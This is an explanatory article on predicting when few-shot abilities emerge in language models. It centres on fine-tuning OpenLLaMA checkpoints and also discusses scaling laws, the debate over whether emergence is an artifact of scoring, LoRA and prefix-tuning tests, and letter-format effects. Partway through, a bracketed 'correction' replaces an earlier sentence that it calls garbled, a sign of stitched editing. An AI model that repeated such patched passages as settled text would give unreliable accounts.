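# Fine-tuning small models to forecast when few-shot abilities will emerge at larger scale

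## Forecasting an ability that no current model shows

Emergence prediction means forecasting how strong a language model must be before it can do a given task, using only models that still fail at it. Before building a bigger model, developers can forecast fairly precisely how well it will predict text. They can say much less about what it will be able to do, because on some tasks every model below a certain strength scores no better than chance, and scores climb above that strength. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to forecast where the climb begins, based on the fact that weaker models start to succeed at a task after being fine-tuned on it.

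### Pretraining loss, checkpoints and prompts

Most of a model's training is pretraining. The model receives text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the true next token would have received a higher probability. The penalty at each step is

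$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{correct token})$$

and pretraining loss is the average of that penalty over the text. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a lower loss means a stronger model. A loss of 2.0 nats corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of $e^{-2.0}$, or about 13.5%, on the correct token; at 1.8 nats the figure is about 16.5%. Gaps of a tenth of a nat look tiny, but they matter a good deal in this subject.

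Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers spend more compute, which they count in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. More parameters (another word for weights) let a model store more patterns, more text gives it more to learn from, and each addition helps a little less than the last. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For models that train on a fixed amount of text, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give the usual form:

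$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is a floor that the loss stays above however large the model is, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to existing models. In Meta's LLaMA 2 family, the loss falls steadily with size. Snell and colleagues read losses of 1.75, 1.675, 1.575 and 1.5 nats off a published chart for the versions with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. The law is based more on observation than on derivation. The loss probably falls smoothly in part because it averages over every kind of text, so a sudden gain in one narrow skill hardly changes it.

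Researchers can get several points on such a curve from one model by saving copies of it, called checkpoints, during pretraining. An early checkpoint is a weaker model than a late one. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens while training models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

The two main ways to get a pretrained model to do a specific task are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a handful of solved examples before a new question, and the model continues the text with its weights unchanged. In fine-tuning, training continues on examples of the task, often thousands, which changes the weights. The forecasts discussed here are about whether a future model will be able to do the task from a few-shot prompt alone.

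### Emergent abilities and flat scores

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of accuracy against training compute, scores stay near random up to some threshold and then clearly rise. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on a test of short arithmetic problems until about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, when accuracy jumped. Google's LaMDA models needed about $10^{23}$ FLOPs for the same jump. The threshold therefore depends on both the task and the model family, and Wei and colleagues warned against treating it as a fixed property of the ability.

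Repeated chance scores can mislead people. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model, trained with around $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, still scored at chance. Wei and colleagues recount that its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM, a larger model without that change, later scored above chance at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs.

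An invented example illustrates the difficulty. Five models take two tests, A and B, each with four options per question, so guessing earns 25%.

| Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy on test A | Accuracy on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 30% | 25% |
| 2.3 | 35% | 25% |
| 2.2 | 40% | 25% |
| 2.1 | 45% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 25% |

On test A, accuracy rises five points for each tenth of a nat. A straight line has only two unknowns, so five scores are enough to fit it well, and a model at 1.9 nats should score about 55%. For test B, suppose that accuracy stays at 25% until the loss falls to some threshold $E$ and rises from there. Both $E = 1.95$ and $E = 1.5$ fit the five scores perfectly, as does the possibility that no model of this kind ever learns the task. The scores rule out a threshold above 2.0 nats but give no information about where a lower threshold might be or how steep the rise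 will be. Testing more weak models only adds more rows of 25%. Noise makes the problem a little worse. On a test of 1,000 questions, a pure guesser's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even a 26% in the bottom row would mean very little.

Snell and colleagues start from the test B column and call models in that position pre-emergence. Using only these models, they try to predict the point of emergence, which is the pretraining loss at which few-shot accuracy will rise above chance. They want a probability distribution over possible thresholds as well as a single best guess. They don't try to predict how high the scores will go afterwards, so their problem is narrower than forecasting a benchmark result. Other researchers had made accurate forecasts for tasks like test A, where models are already improving. Snell and colleagues knew of no method for tasks like test B when they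 wrote, though others had begun to look for finer-grained scores or for patterns across model families.

These forecasts would be useful in practice because they give advance warning. A developer choosing between two sets of training data would like to know which one will lead to a coding ability without paying to train a large model on each. A government worried that a model could help people make biological weapons or malicious software would want to know before the model exists.

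### The benchmarks

Six tests recur in this work.

- MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing earns 25%, and *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) put expert accuracy at roughly 89.8%.
- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The answer is a number, so guessing earns next to nothing.
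- CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, has 12,247 questions that call for everyday knowledge. There are five options, and *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) accordingly lists chance as 20%.
- CoLA consists of 10,657 English sentences that a model must label grammatical or ungrammatical. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, took them from the linguistics literature. The usual score is a correlation with the true labels, which is zero for a guesser.
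- APPS, from *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), has 10,000 programming problems, from introductory to competition level. Test cases decide whether a program is right.
- SWE-bench gives a model a real software project and a description of a fault or request to resolve by editing the code. *SWE-bench* (2023) drew 2,294 such issues from 12 Python projects, and the best model of the time resolved 1.96% of them.

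The older tests are now easy for leading models. MMLU scores rose from 32.4% for GPT-2 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, after which companies largely stopped reporting them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places the best models at or above the human level on MMLU. Even earlier, a high score on GSM8K had stopped requiring a large model. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained for the task, that reached 81.5%. By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to drop the test because some of its checks rejected correct solutions and its problems had appeared in models' training data.

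An old test is useful for checking a forecasting method because researchers can make a forecast using only weaker models, then use stronger ones to see where accuracy rose above chance. They would have to wait to check a forecast of an ability that no model has yet.

### Whether the jump comes from the scoring

If the sudden rise were only a product of how researchers mark the answers, a better marking scheme would turn test B into test A and there would be little left to forecast. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue for roughly this. Their model of the effect is simple. Suppose a sum has a five-token answer, the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the marker accepts only a perfect answer. If the tokens are independent,

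$$\text{accuracy} = p^5$$

As $p$ rises in even steps from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, accuracy rises from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%, which looks like an ability appearing suddenly. But the expected number of wrong tokens, $5(1-p)$, falls linearly over the same steps, from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

They found this pattern in real models. In the GPT-3 family, scores on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition jumped under exact marking but improved steadily under token edit distance, which counts the wrong tokens. When they generated more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance, so some of the flat stretch had come from tests too short to register rare successes. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had listed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures: exact match and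 a multiple-choice mark of one or zero. The jumps that Google's LaMDA had shown on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities a model gives to the options and not just its top pick.

This explanation is convincing for arithmetic but harder to apply to MMLU, where the answer is a single letter rather than five tokens that must all be correct. Du and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy stayed near 25% until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats. The threshold remained when they scored the same checkpoints by the probability of the correct option, which is a continuous measure.

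The Brier score needs more care, because it did improve before the threshold. For one question it is the sum, over the options, of the squared gap between the model's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that puts 25% on every option scores

$$0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

A model that always puts 70% on option A and 10% on each of the other three has an average Brier score of 1.02 if the right answers are spread evenly across the four letters. It can improve to 0.75 just by giving each option 25%, without learning any history or chemistry. Du and colleagues point out that early gains on MMLU left the score above 0.75, and that it began to fall below that level only at the threshold.

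Two other groups got similar results with other models. Snell and colleagues saw a threshold on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA even when they scored OpenLLaMA checkpoints by log-probability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, plotted Brier scores on MMLU against compute and found a sharp improvement between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOPs. They smoothed the curve by changing the questions rather than the scoring. They removed the lettered options and checked which answer text the model assigned the highest probability. This suggests that some of the improvement at the MMLU threshold comes from skill at lettered questions rather than knowledge of the subjects.

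In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers. The clusters persisted under a continuous error measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced the split by itself. These were small models on an artificial task, so I would not use them to predict where a threshold will appear in MMLU.

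*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks abrupt under one measure and gradual under another.

A forecaster does not need to answer that question. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on correct answers improved in six BIG-Bench tasks among models whose accuracy was flat, but they could not tell from this at what scale accuracy would start to improve. The all-or-nothing result is also often the one people care about, since a program that nearly works may be useless.

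In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak compares the dispute to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily while the share of successful attempts rises sharply, so a coach who wants to predict when the athlete will clear the hurdle should measure height. But long reasoning takes many steps, and an error in any of them can ruin the rest. Barak argues that people may not know how to break such a task into measurable parts until something has solved it.

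[Correction to the paragraph on *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*: its last sentence came out garbled. It should read: "These are small models on an artificial task, so they say little about MMLU, but all-or-nothing marking cannot have produced the split by itself."]

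## The point of emergence and how fine-tuning moves it

Snell and colleagues locate the point of emergence by fitting a bent line to the scores of one family of models:

$$\text{Perf} = A \cdot \max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Perf is the task score, $L$ is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and $E$ is the point of emergence, the loss at which the score starts to rise. When $L$ is above $E$, the max term is zero because $E - L$ is negative, so the score stays at $B$. On a multiple-choice test, $B$ is roughly the score from random guessing. Once $L$ drops below $E$, the score rises by $A$ points for each nat that the loss falls further. This shape is called a ReLU, and its corner is called the elbow.

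For OpenLLaMA, a family of openly published models, few-shot scores on MMLU put $E$ at 1.814 nats. Take $B$ as 25% and, purely for the sake of the sum, $A$ as 100 points per nat. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.90 has not reached the elbow, so the formula gives 25%. At 1.75 nats it gives

$$100 \times (1.814 - 1.75) + 25 = 31.4\%$$

The same line would pass 100% at a loss of about 1.06, so it can only describe scores fairly near the elbow.

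Snell and colleagues fit the line by choosing the values of $A$, $B$ and $E$ that minimize the squared gaps between the formula and the measured scores. Fitting three unknowns requires at least three checkpoints, and some must lie past the elbow, because the elbow can't be located from flat scores like those on test B. They therefore also used their larger models to locate the few-shot elbow.

### Why a bent line

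Other researchers had already found that an exponential curve describes the link between loss and task performance well. Snell and colleagues chose the bent line anyway because its elbow marks a specific point of emergence. An exponential curve rises at least slightly everywhere, so anyone using it has to pick a cut-off, such as two points above chance, and the point of emergence depends on that choice.

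The drawback appears when accuracy rises gradually. For example, a model family might start to improve at exactly 2.0 nats, with an accuracy from then on of $25 + 100(2.0 - L)^2$ per cent. It would score 26% at 1.9 nats, 29% at 1.8 and 50% at 1.5. A bent line fitted to many evenly spaced checkpoints down to 1.5 nats, with the floor held at 25%, has its elbow at about 1.86 nats, well after the real start. If the strongest checkpoint is at 1.7 nats instead, the elbow is at about 1.91. The ability is the same in both cases, and the elbow moves only because the choice of models changed. On a gradual rise, the elbow marks roughly where improvement becomes noticeable over the range of models used.

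Snell and colleagues found a mild case of this on GSM8K. The few-shot elbow is at 1.984 nats, and three checkpoints of their smallest model are already past it but score under 3%. Always giving the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6%. Without the larger models, nobody would have guessed that these checkpoints were past emergence, and the researchers treat them as pre-emergence.

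Du and colleagues use a less rigid definition. Performance above chance is zero until the loss $L$ falls below a threshold $\eta$, then follows any function $f(L)$ that rises as the loss falls further. This covers both sudden and gradual improvement, but estimating $\eta$ from real scores still requires choosing $f$.

A more recent compromise comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They call it the floored sigmoid:

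$$\text{accuracy} = \max\big(F,\ \ell + (u - \ell)\,\sigma(\beta C + \gamma)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$C$ is the logarithm of compute or of parameter count. Accuracy stays at the floor $F$ until the S-shaped curve $\sigma$ raises the second term above it, and it can level off at a ceiling $u$ below 100%. Like the bent line, this curve has a definite starting point, but its rise need not be straight. It has five constants to estimate instead of three, so fitting it requires more informative data. Van Adrichem and colleagues get those data by giving weak models part of the solution as a hint, and their full formula adds a term for the size of the hint.

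### Loss as the measure of scale

Snell and colleagues measure a model's strength by its loss because parameter count leaves out how much text the model has read. A model with 7 billion parameters can be weaker early in its training than a finished model with 3 billion. The scaling law given earlier, which holds for a fixed amount of text, makes the point more exactly. Setting the loss equal to a threshold $\eta$ and solving for size gives

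$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Training on more text lowers the floor $L_\infty$, so a smaller model can reach the same loss. The parameter count at which an ability emerges therefore changes with the training budget, though the loss at which it emerges might not.

The method works only if models of different sizes score alike when their losses match. Snell and colleagues checked this with OpenLLaMA V1 models of 3B, 7B and 13B parameters. They plotted few-shot scores against loss for checkpoints of each model on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA. On each task the three sizes followed the same curve, with the same elbow and a similar climb after it. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint and plotted the scores again. The elbow had moved, but the three sizes still scored alike at the same loss. The second result matters more for forecasting, because the method compares fine-tuned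 models by the loss they had before fine-tuning.

Du and colleagues had found the same agreement among prompted models. Besides the three long training runs described earlier, they trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens of text. Final scores on 12 tasks mostly fell on shared curves of score against loss, regardless of model size or amount of text. They also read scores for Meta's first LLaMA models off published charts. The one exception was the 65-billion-parameter version, which did worse early in its training than smaller models at the same loss. They suspect that smoothing in the original charts caused this, but they had no checkpoints to test it on.

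Pretraining loss is an average, so two models could have the same loss and be good at different things. Researchers have observed that this rarely happens among models with the same architecture and training text, but no theorem guarantees it.

If only loss matters, checkpoints from one training run can stand in for a series of separately trained models. Snell and colleagues did not have to pretrain any models because OpenLLaMA's developers had published their checkpoints.

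Loss works best as a measure within one model family. It depends on the text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses across different training sets. Their MMLU threshold of about 2.2 nats is therefore compatible with the OpenLLaMA elbow at 1.814. When Snell and colleagues measured the loss of the same OpenLLaMA V1 models on C4, a public collection of web text, instead of on the training data, the MMLU elbow moved from 1.814 to 2.226 nats.

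Pretraining loss also may not predict how well a model performs after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with different architectures had equal pretraining losses but performed differently once fine-tuned. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Their explanation is that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to any later change. Since extra pretraining normally lowers the loss, ranking these two models by loss would probably have put the worse one first.

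Snell and colleagues saw no such reversal, perhaps because their models were not trained for long enough. The smallest OpenLLaMA model was trained on about 330 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the longer OLMo run. Many recent small models are closer to the OLMo figure.

Chance also affects the point of emergence, at least in very small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) defines this point within a single training run, as the first step at which the model's top prediction is the correct token. It tested ten random starting points for each model size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, all ten models learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some never did, so no single threshold describes every run at those sizes. The OpenLLaMA models are much larger, but their tasks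 are also harder. Snell and colleagues had only one training run per size, so they could not measure how much the elbow might vary between runs.

### Fine-tuning the OpenLLaMA checkpoints

The main experiment tests how fine-tuning on a task affects the elbow. Each OpenLLaMA V1 model was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open dataset. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of all three sizes on the full training data for each task, updating every weight. They then repeated this for the 3B checkpoints alone with a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the data, plus a few sizes in between near the point where the 3B models stopped showing any improvement. For each fraction they drew two random samples, in case one was unusually helpful or unhelpful.

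The table shows the size of the experiment on the 3B model, counting one run per checkpoint on the full data and two on each fraction. The last column gives the few-shot elbow, fitted to the prompted scores of all three model sizes.

| Task | 3B checkpoints | Smallest fraction of the data | Fine-tuning runs | Few-shot elbow (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6 | 1/16 | 78 | 1.814 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 1/32 | 104 | 1.984 |
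| CommonsenseQA | 9 | 1/32 | 153 | 1.827 |
| CoLA | 9 | 1/128 | 189 | 1.833 |

The fine-tuning data came from the benchmarks. Three of them have a training set, but MMLU does not, so the researchers trained on its test questions and measured accuracy on its separate validation questions. For GSM8K, the models learned to write the worked solution before the answer. In most cases the researchers stopped training when the loss on held-out examples stopped improving. But for CoLA, the models' scores kept rising after that point when there was little data, so the researchers used the score to decide when to stop.

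After fine-tuning, scores still stayed flat and then climbed, but the climb began at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model. This change is the emergence shift, and the choice of checkpoints gives an idea of its size. The researchers had planned to use the same six checkpoints for every task, starting with a 3B model about 4% of the way through training, at 42 billion tokens. On some tasks, even that checkpoint was well past emergence after fine-tuning on all the data, so they had to add earlier ones. The finished 3B model, trained on a trillion tokens, was still at or near chance on all four tasks when prompted without fine-tuning.

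On both MMLU and GSM8K, each increase in the number of fine-tuning examples moved the elbow further towards weak models. This steady trend makes a forecast conceivable, whereas a single shift would show only that fine-tuning helps. Snell and colleagues later fit a curve to the trend.

The shift can also be too large to measure, as it was on CoLA with the full training set. The elbow moved below every checkpoint in the study, even one trained on only 10 billion tokens. All the fine-tuned models were on the climbing part of the line, so their scores could only limit where the elbow might be. With less data, the elbow came back into the range of the checkpoints, so a bigger fine-tuning set is not always more useful for locating it. The CoLA experiment therefore goes down to 1/128 of the training set.

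Fine-tuning also raised the flat part of the line. Snell and colleagues think this is mostly because the models pick up trivial regularities, such as which answer is most common. In the formula, that raises $B$ and leaves $E$ unchanged. A fine-tuned model that scores slightly better than a prompted one has therefore not necessarily passed the point of emergence. The sign of emergence is that stronger checkpoints score higher than weaker ones given the same data.

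### The same shift across many model families

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar shift with a different experiment. They collected 56 base models, which had only been pretrained, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They limited their analysis of emergence to models from before November 2023, because the pretraining data for later models often included similar tasks. Going by the training dates they list, that leaves 34 models from about ten families. Five of these are OpenLLaMA models, so the two studies overlap a little.

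They measured scale in compute, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Their bent line for these models is

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \cdot \max(\log C - c_e,\ 0) + r$$

where $C$ is compute in FLOPs, $c_e$ is the logarithm of the compute at which accuracy starts to rise, $\alpha$ is the slope and $r$ is chance accuracy. They fixed $r$ in advance, while Snell and colleagues estimated the floor from the scores.

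The fine-tuning data for MMLU consisted of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The researchers measured each model's MMLU accuracy at several stages of fine-tuning and refitted the line at each stage. They also fitted a straight line, with no elbow, to accuracy against log compute. The last column gives the straight line's $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that it accounts for.

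| Examples seen in fine-tuning | Point of emergence on MMLU (FLOPs) | $R^2$ of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.95 |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, models needed only about a twenty-third as much compute to beat chance. The threshold fell from roughly the level of Pythia 6.9B to that of Pythia 410M, both from the same family of research models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar results for GSM8K after fine-tuning on other collections of maths problems.

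$R^2$ improves mostly because the elbow moves. A straight line fits badly when many models are on the flat stretch, and much better once the elbow is below nearly all of them. By the end, only the two smallest of the 34 models were still under the threshold.

By the compute estimate above, all seven models below the original threshold of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs belong to the Pythia family, so the estimate of how far the elbow moved below that level depends largely on Pythia. The pooled threshold is also only approximate for any one family. Pythia 12B used about $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, well above the threshold, but still scored no better than chance before fine-tuning.

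That is a drawback of measuring scale in compute. A developer knows the compute of a planned model before training it, and compute is comparable across model families. But models trained with equal compute can have quite different abilities, depending on the training text and on how the developer divides the compute between model size and training time. Loss reflects those choices and gives a cleaner curve, as long as all the models share their training text and tokenizer. The single-family design of Snell and colleagues is better for locating an elbow precisely, while the 56-model study is stronger evidence that the shift isn't specific to OpenLLaMA.

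In the table, the threshold fell by a factor of about 5 between 6,400 and 16,000 examples but only halved between 16,000 and 64,000. Part of this difference may come from how the experiment was run. Snell and colleagues started a new fine-tuning run for each amount of data and generally continued until the model stopped improving. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took their measurements partway through one long run. They used batches of 64 examples and spent the first 50 batches raising the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. At 6,400 examples a model had seen 100 batches, half of them during this warm-up, so it had probably learned less than it could have from the same examples. I would therefore not infer a precise relation between data and shift from these four rows.

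A model trained on MMLU's own questions, as in the OpenLLaMA experiment, might improve partly by learning facts or habits peculiar to MMLU. Here, the elbow moved even though the training questions came from other tests. Those questions shared MMLU's lettered format, so practice with that format may explain part of the gain. But the elbow also moved in both studies on GSM8K, which has no lettered options.

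## Whether fine-tuning teaches the ability or draws it out

Suppose a checkpoint scores 25% on MMLU when prompted and 35% after fine-tuning. It may have learned some history and chemistry from the training questions (teaching). It may have already had this knowledge and learned only how to answer with a letter (format). Or it may have already had both the knowledge and the ability to answer with a letter, and a small change to the weights made it use them (drawing out). More than one of these explanations can be true.

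If fine-tuning teaches the skill, it should take many examples, because each one contains only a little of what the model has to learn, and the subject matter of the examples should affect how well it learns. Without fine-tuning, a model would have to learn the skill from its pretraining text. The forecast would then be an estimate of when pretraining will have taught the skill, and it could fail if the text contains little relevant material.

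If the obstacle is format, fine-tuning on questions about almost any subject should help if they have the same layout as the test, and rewriting the test in another layout should weaken or remove the threshold. The forecast would then mostly concern the layout. Weaker models would already have much of the knowledge the test requires, and a developer could make the ability emerge earlier by adding quizzes to the pretraining text.

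If fine-tuning draws out a skill the model already has, a few examples or a tiny change to the weights should be enough to bring it out. A developer could then use the forecast to learn when a prompt alone will do so. That date would be too late for a government worried about weapons, since anyone able to fine-tune today's model could have the skill now.

### LoRA, prefixes and longer prompts

Snell and colleagues looked for the cause by trying other ways to adapt the OpenLLaMA checkpoints to MMLU. One was LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which restricts how fine-tuning can change the weights. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ alone and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

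$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank, and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so the correction can only change the matrix's output along one direction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers and rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192.

They tried low-rank fine-tuning at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 64, and set the scaling so that the corrections would be about as large as in full fine-tuning. Even at rank 1, the elbow moved about as far as it did with full fine-tuning.

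Prefix tuning doesn't change the model's weights. The researchers put eight vectors, which the model processes like extra words, in front of each question and trained only those vectors. Models already past the elbow scored higher, but the elbow didn't move. A longer prefix made training less stable and usually gave worse results, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a better-trained prefix would move the elbow.

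The number of solved examples in the prompt made no meaningful difference either. The elbow was in about the same place with five examples as with none.

Snell and colleagues conclude that changing the weights may be necessary to move the elbow. They call this explanation incomplete, partly because they did not try prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which might have moved the elbow too. The experiments also do not show what the weight changes do. Fine-tuning might bring out an ability the model already has, or it might speed up a sudden internal change that pretraining would have produced later.

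*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* provides some evidence for such internal changes. Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. In Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, abilities appeared abruptly during training, when the model learned the attention patterns that the task needed. If the OpenLLaMA models develop in the same way, a pre-emergence checkpoint lacks some of these patterns, and fine-tuning has to create them. That would be a kind of teaching, though the missing part could be small and have nothing to do with history or chemistry.

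### Lettered options

On MMLU, the missing part could be the ability to answer with letters. To answer a lettered question about the capital of France, a model has to work out that the answer is "Paris", find the label next to it, and produce that label. Researchers call this symbol binding. A model that can produce "Paris" when asked the question without options can still fail at it, and small models often have a strong bias towards option A whatever the question.

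Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, tested this on OLMo-1B. They fine-tuned checkpoints on 32,000 lettered examples, half from SciQ (science questions) and half from SWAG (everyday situations), then gave the models other lettered tests. For comparison, they scored the original models without letters, by the probability of each option's text (cloze scoring). The table gives accuracy in per cent for the final checkpoint.

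| Test | Guessing | Letters, no examples | Letters, three examples | Cloze | Letters after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 25.0 | 24.6 | 23.8 | 39.8 | 51.0 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 50.0 | 51.6 | 46.9 | 73.4 | 62.4 |
| CopyColors (four options) | 25.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

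CopyColors is a synthetic test that isolates the ability to follow the format. The model scored 97% under cloze scoring but near chance when it had to answer with letters. Putting three solved examples in the prompt did not help, which fits the finding that five examples did not move the OpenLLaMA elbow. A model that can't bind symbols to answers apparently doesn't learn to from a few examples.

The ten checkpoints show the same pattern during pretraining. On ARC-Easy and on SocialIQA, a test about social situations, prompted scores were flat or noisy throughout, but after the fine-tuning, later checkpoints consistently scored higher than earlier ones. The models had been improving all along, but the lettered prompts did not reveal it.

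Fine-tuning on 32,000 examples could also have taught some of the subject matter. To help separate the two effects, Bunn and colleagues repeated the experiment with each training set alone. The model trained on SciQ learned the letters perfectly, scoring 100% on CopyColors, while the one trained on SWAG scored only 67%. The SciQ model also did better on CommonsenseQA, with 49.1% against 35.2%, although SWAG is closer in subject, as the format explanation predicts. On HellaSwag, however, the SWAG model scored 52.8% and the SciQ model 33.5%, despite the SciQ model's better command of letters. SWAG and HellaSwag both involve choosing how a situation continues, so practice at that task seems to have mattered as well.

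The gap between the last two columns is harder to interpret. In cloze scoring, a model may spread its probability over several wordings of the right answer, and it judges each option without seeing the others. These faults could explain the 15-point gap on CommonsenseQA as easily as new knowledge could. On PIQA, cloze scoring gave a result 11 points higher than fine-tuning did, so learning to answer with letters did not bring out everything the model knew.

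Rewriting the tests gives cleaner evidence because it changes only the layout of the questions, not the models or the facts tested. As described earlier, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got a much smoother curve on MMLU when they removed the letters. They also made the opposite change to HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of harder school science questions), which researchers normally score by cloze. Both tests showed a threshold when rewritten as lettered questions, even under the Brier score. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, an account of a competition on evaluating models early in training, likewise notes that cloze-style MMLU gave informative learning curves while the lettered version did not.

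Models trained after November 2023 were well ahead of older ones of equal compute on the lettered versions of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, but rewriting the questions in cloze form removed that lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models are better at multiple choice but don't necessarily know more. A forecast for lettered MMLU therefore partly predicts when a model will have seen enough similar questions.

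This leaves a puzzle about prefix tuning, because if format is most of the problem on MMLU, one might expect a trained prefix to fix it. Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a similar method that keeps the model's weights fixed and trains ten vectors, about 0.0006% of a 7B model's parameters, to convey a benchmark's format. The training takes about 80 steps.

"Format" probably covers two things here. A model that can already bind symbols may still ramble or put its answer where the scoring program can't find it, and a prefix can correct that. But a model that hasn't learned to bind symbols lacks an operation, and adding it may require changing the weights. This would explain why the prefix in the OpenLLaMA experiment helped only the models past the elbow, though poor training of the prefix could explain it too.

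### Problems with worked solutions

GSM8K has no lettered answer choices, so symbol binding can't explain its threshold. Snell and colleagues' prompt already included six worked solutions that showed the models how to lay out an answer, but fine-tuning still moved the elbow.

A broader version of the format explanation might still apply, because a model can be able to do the arithmetic but unused to writing out solutions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested how much this kind of familiarity matters. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They first trained each model on a single problem with a known answer. Then they had it answer each benchmark question repeatedly and rewarded it whenever it gave its most common answer to that question. The models were given only one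 correct answer, so the procedure could hardly have taught them much mathematics.

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, and versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason. The fine-tuned versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average. This gap nearly disappeared after every model went through the procedure, which suggests that the base model already had most of the skill. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on a stronger model's output, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that training on a strong teacher's solutions can add real reasoning ability.

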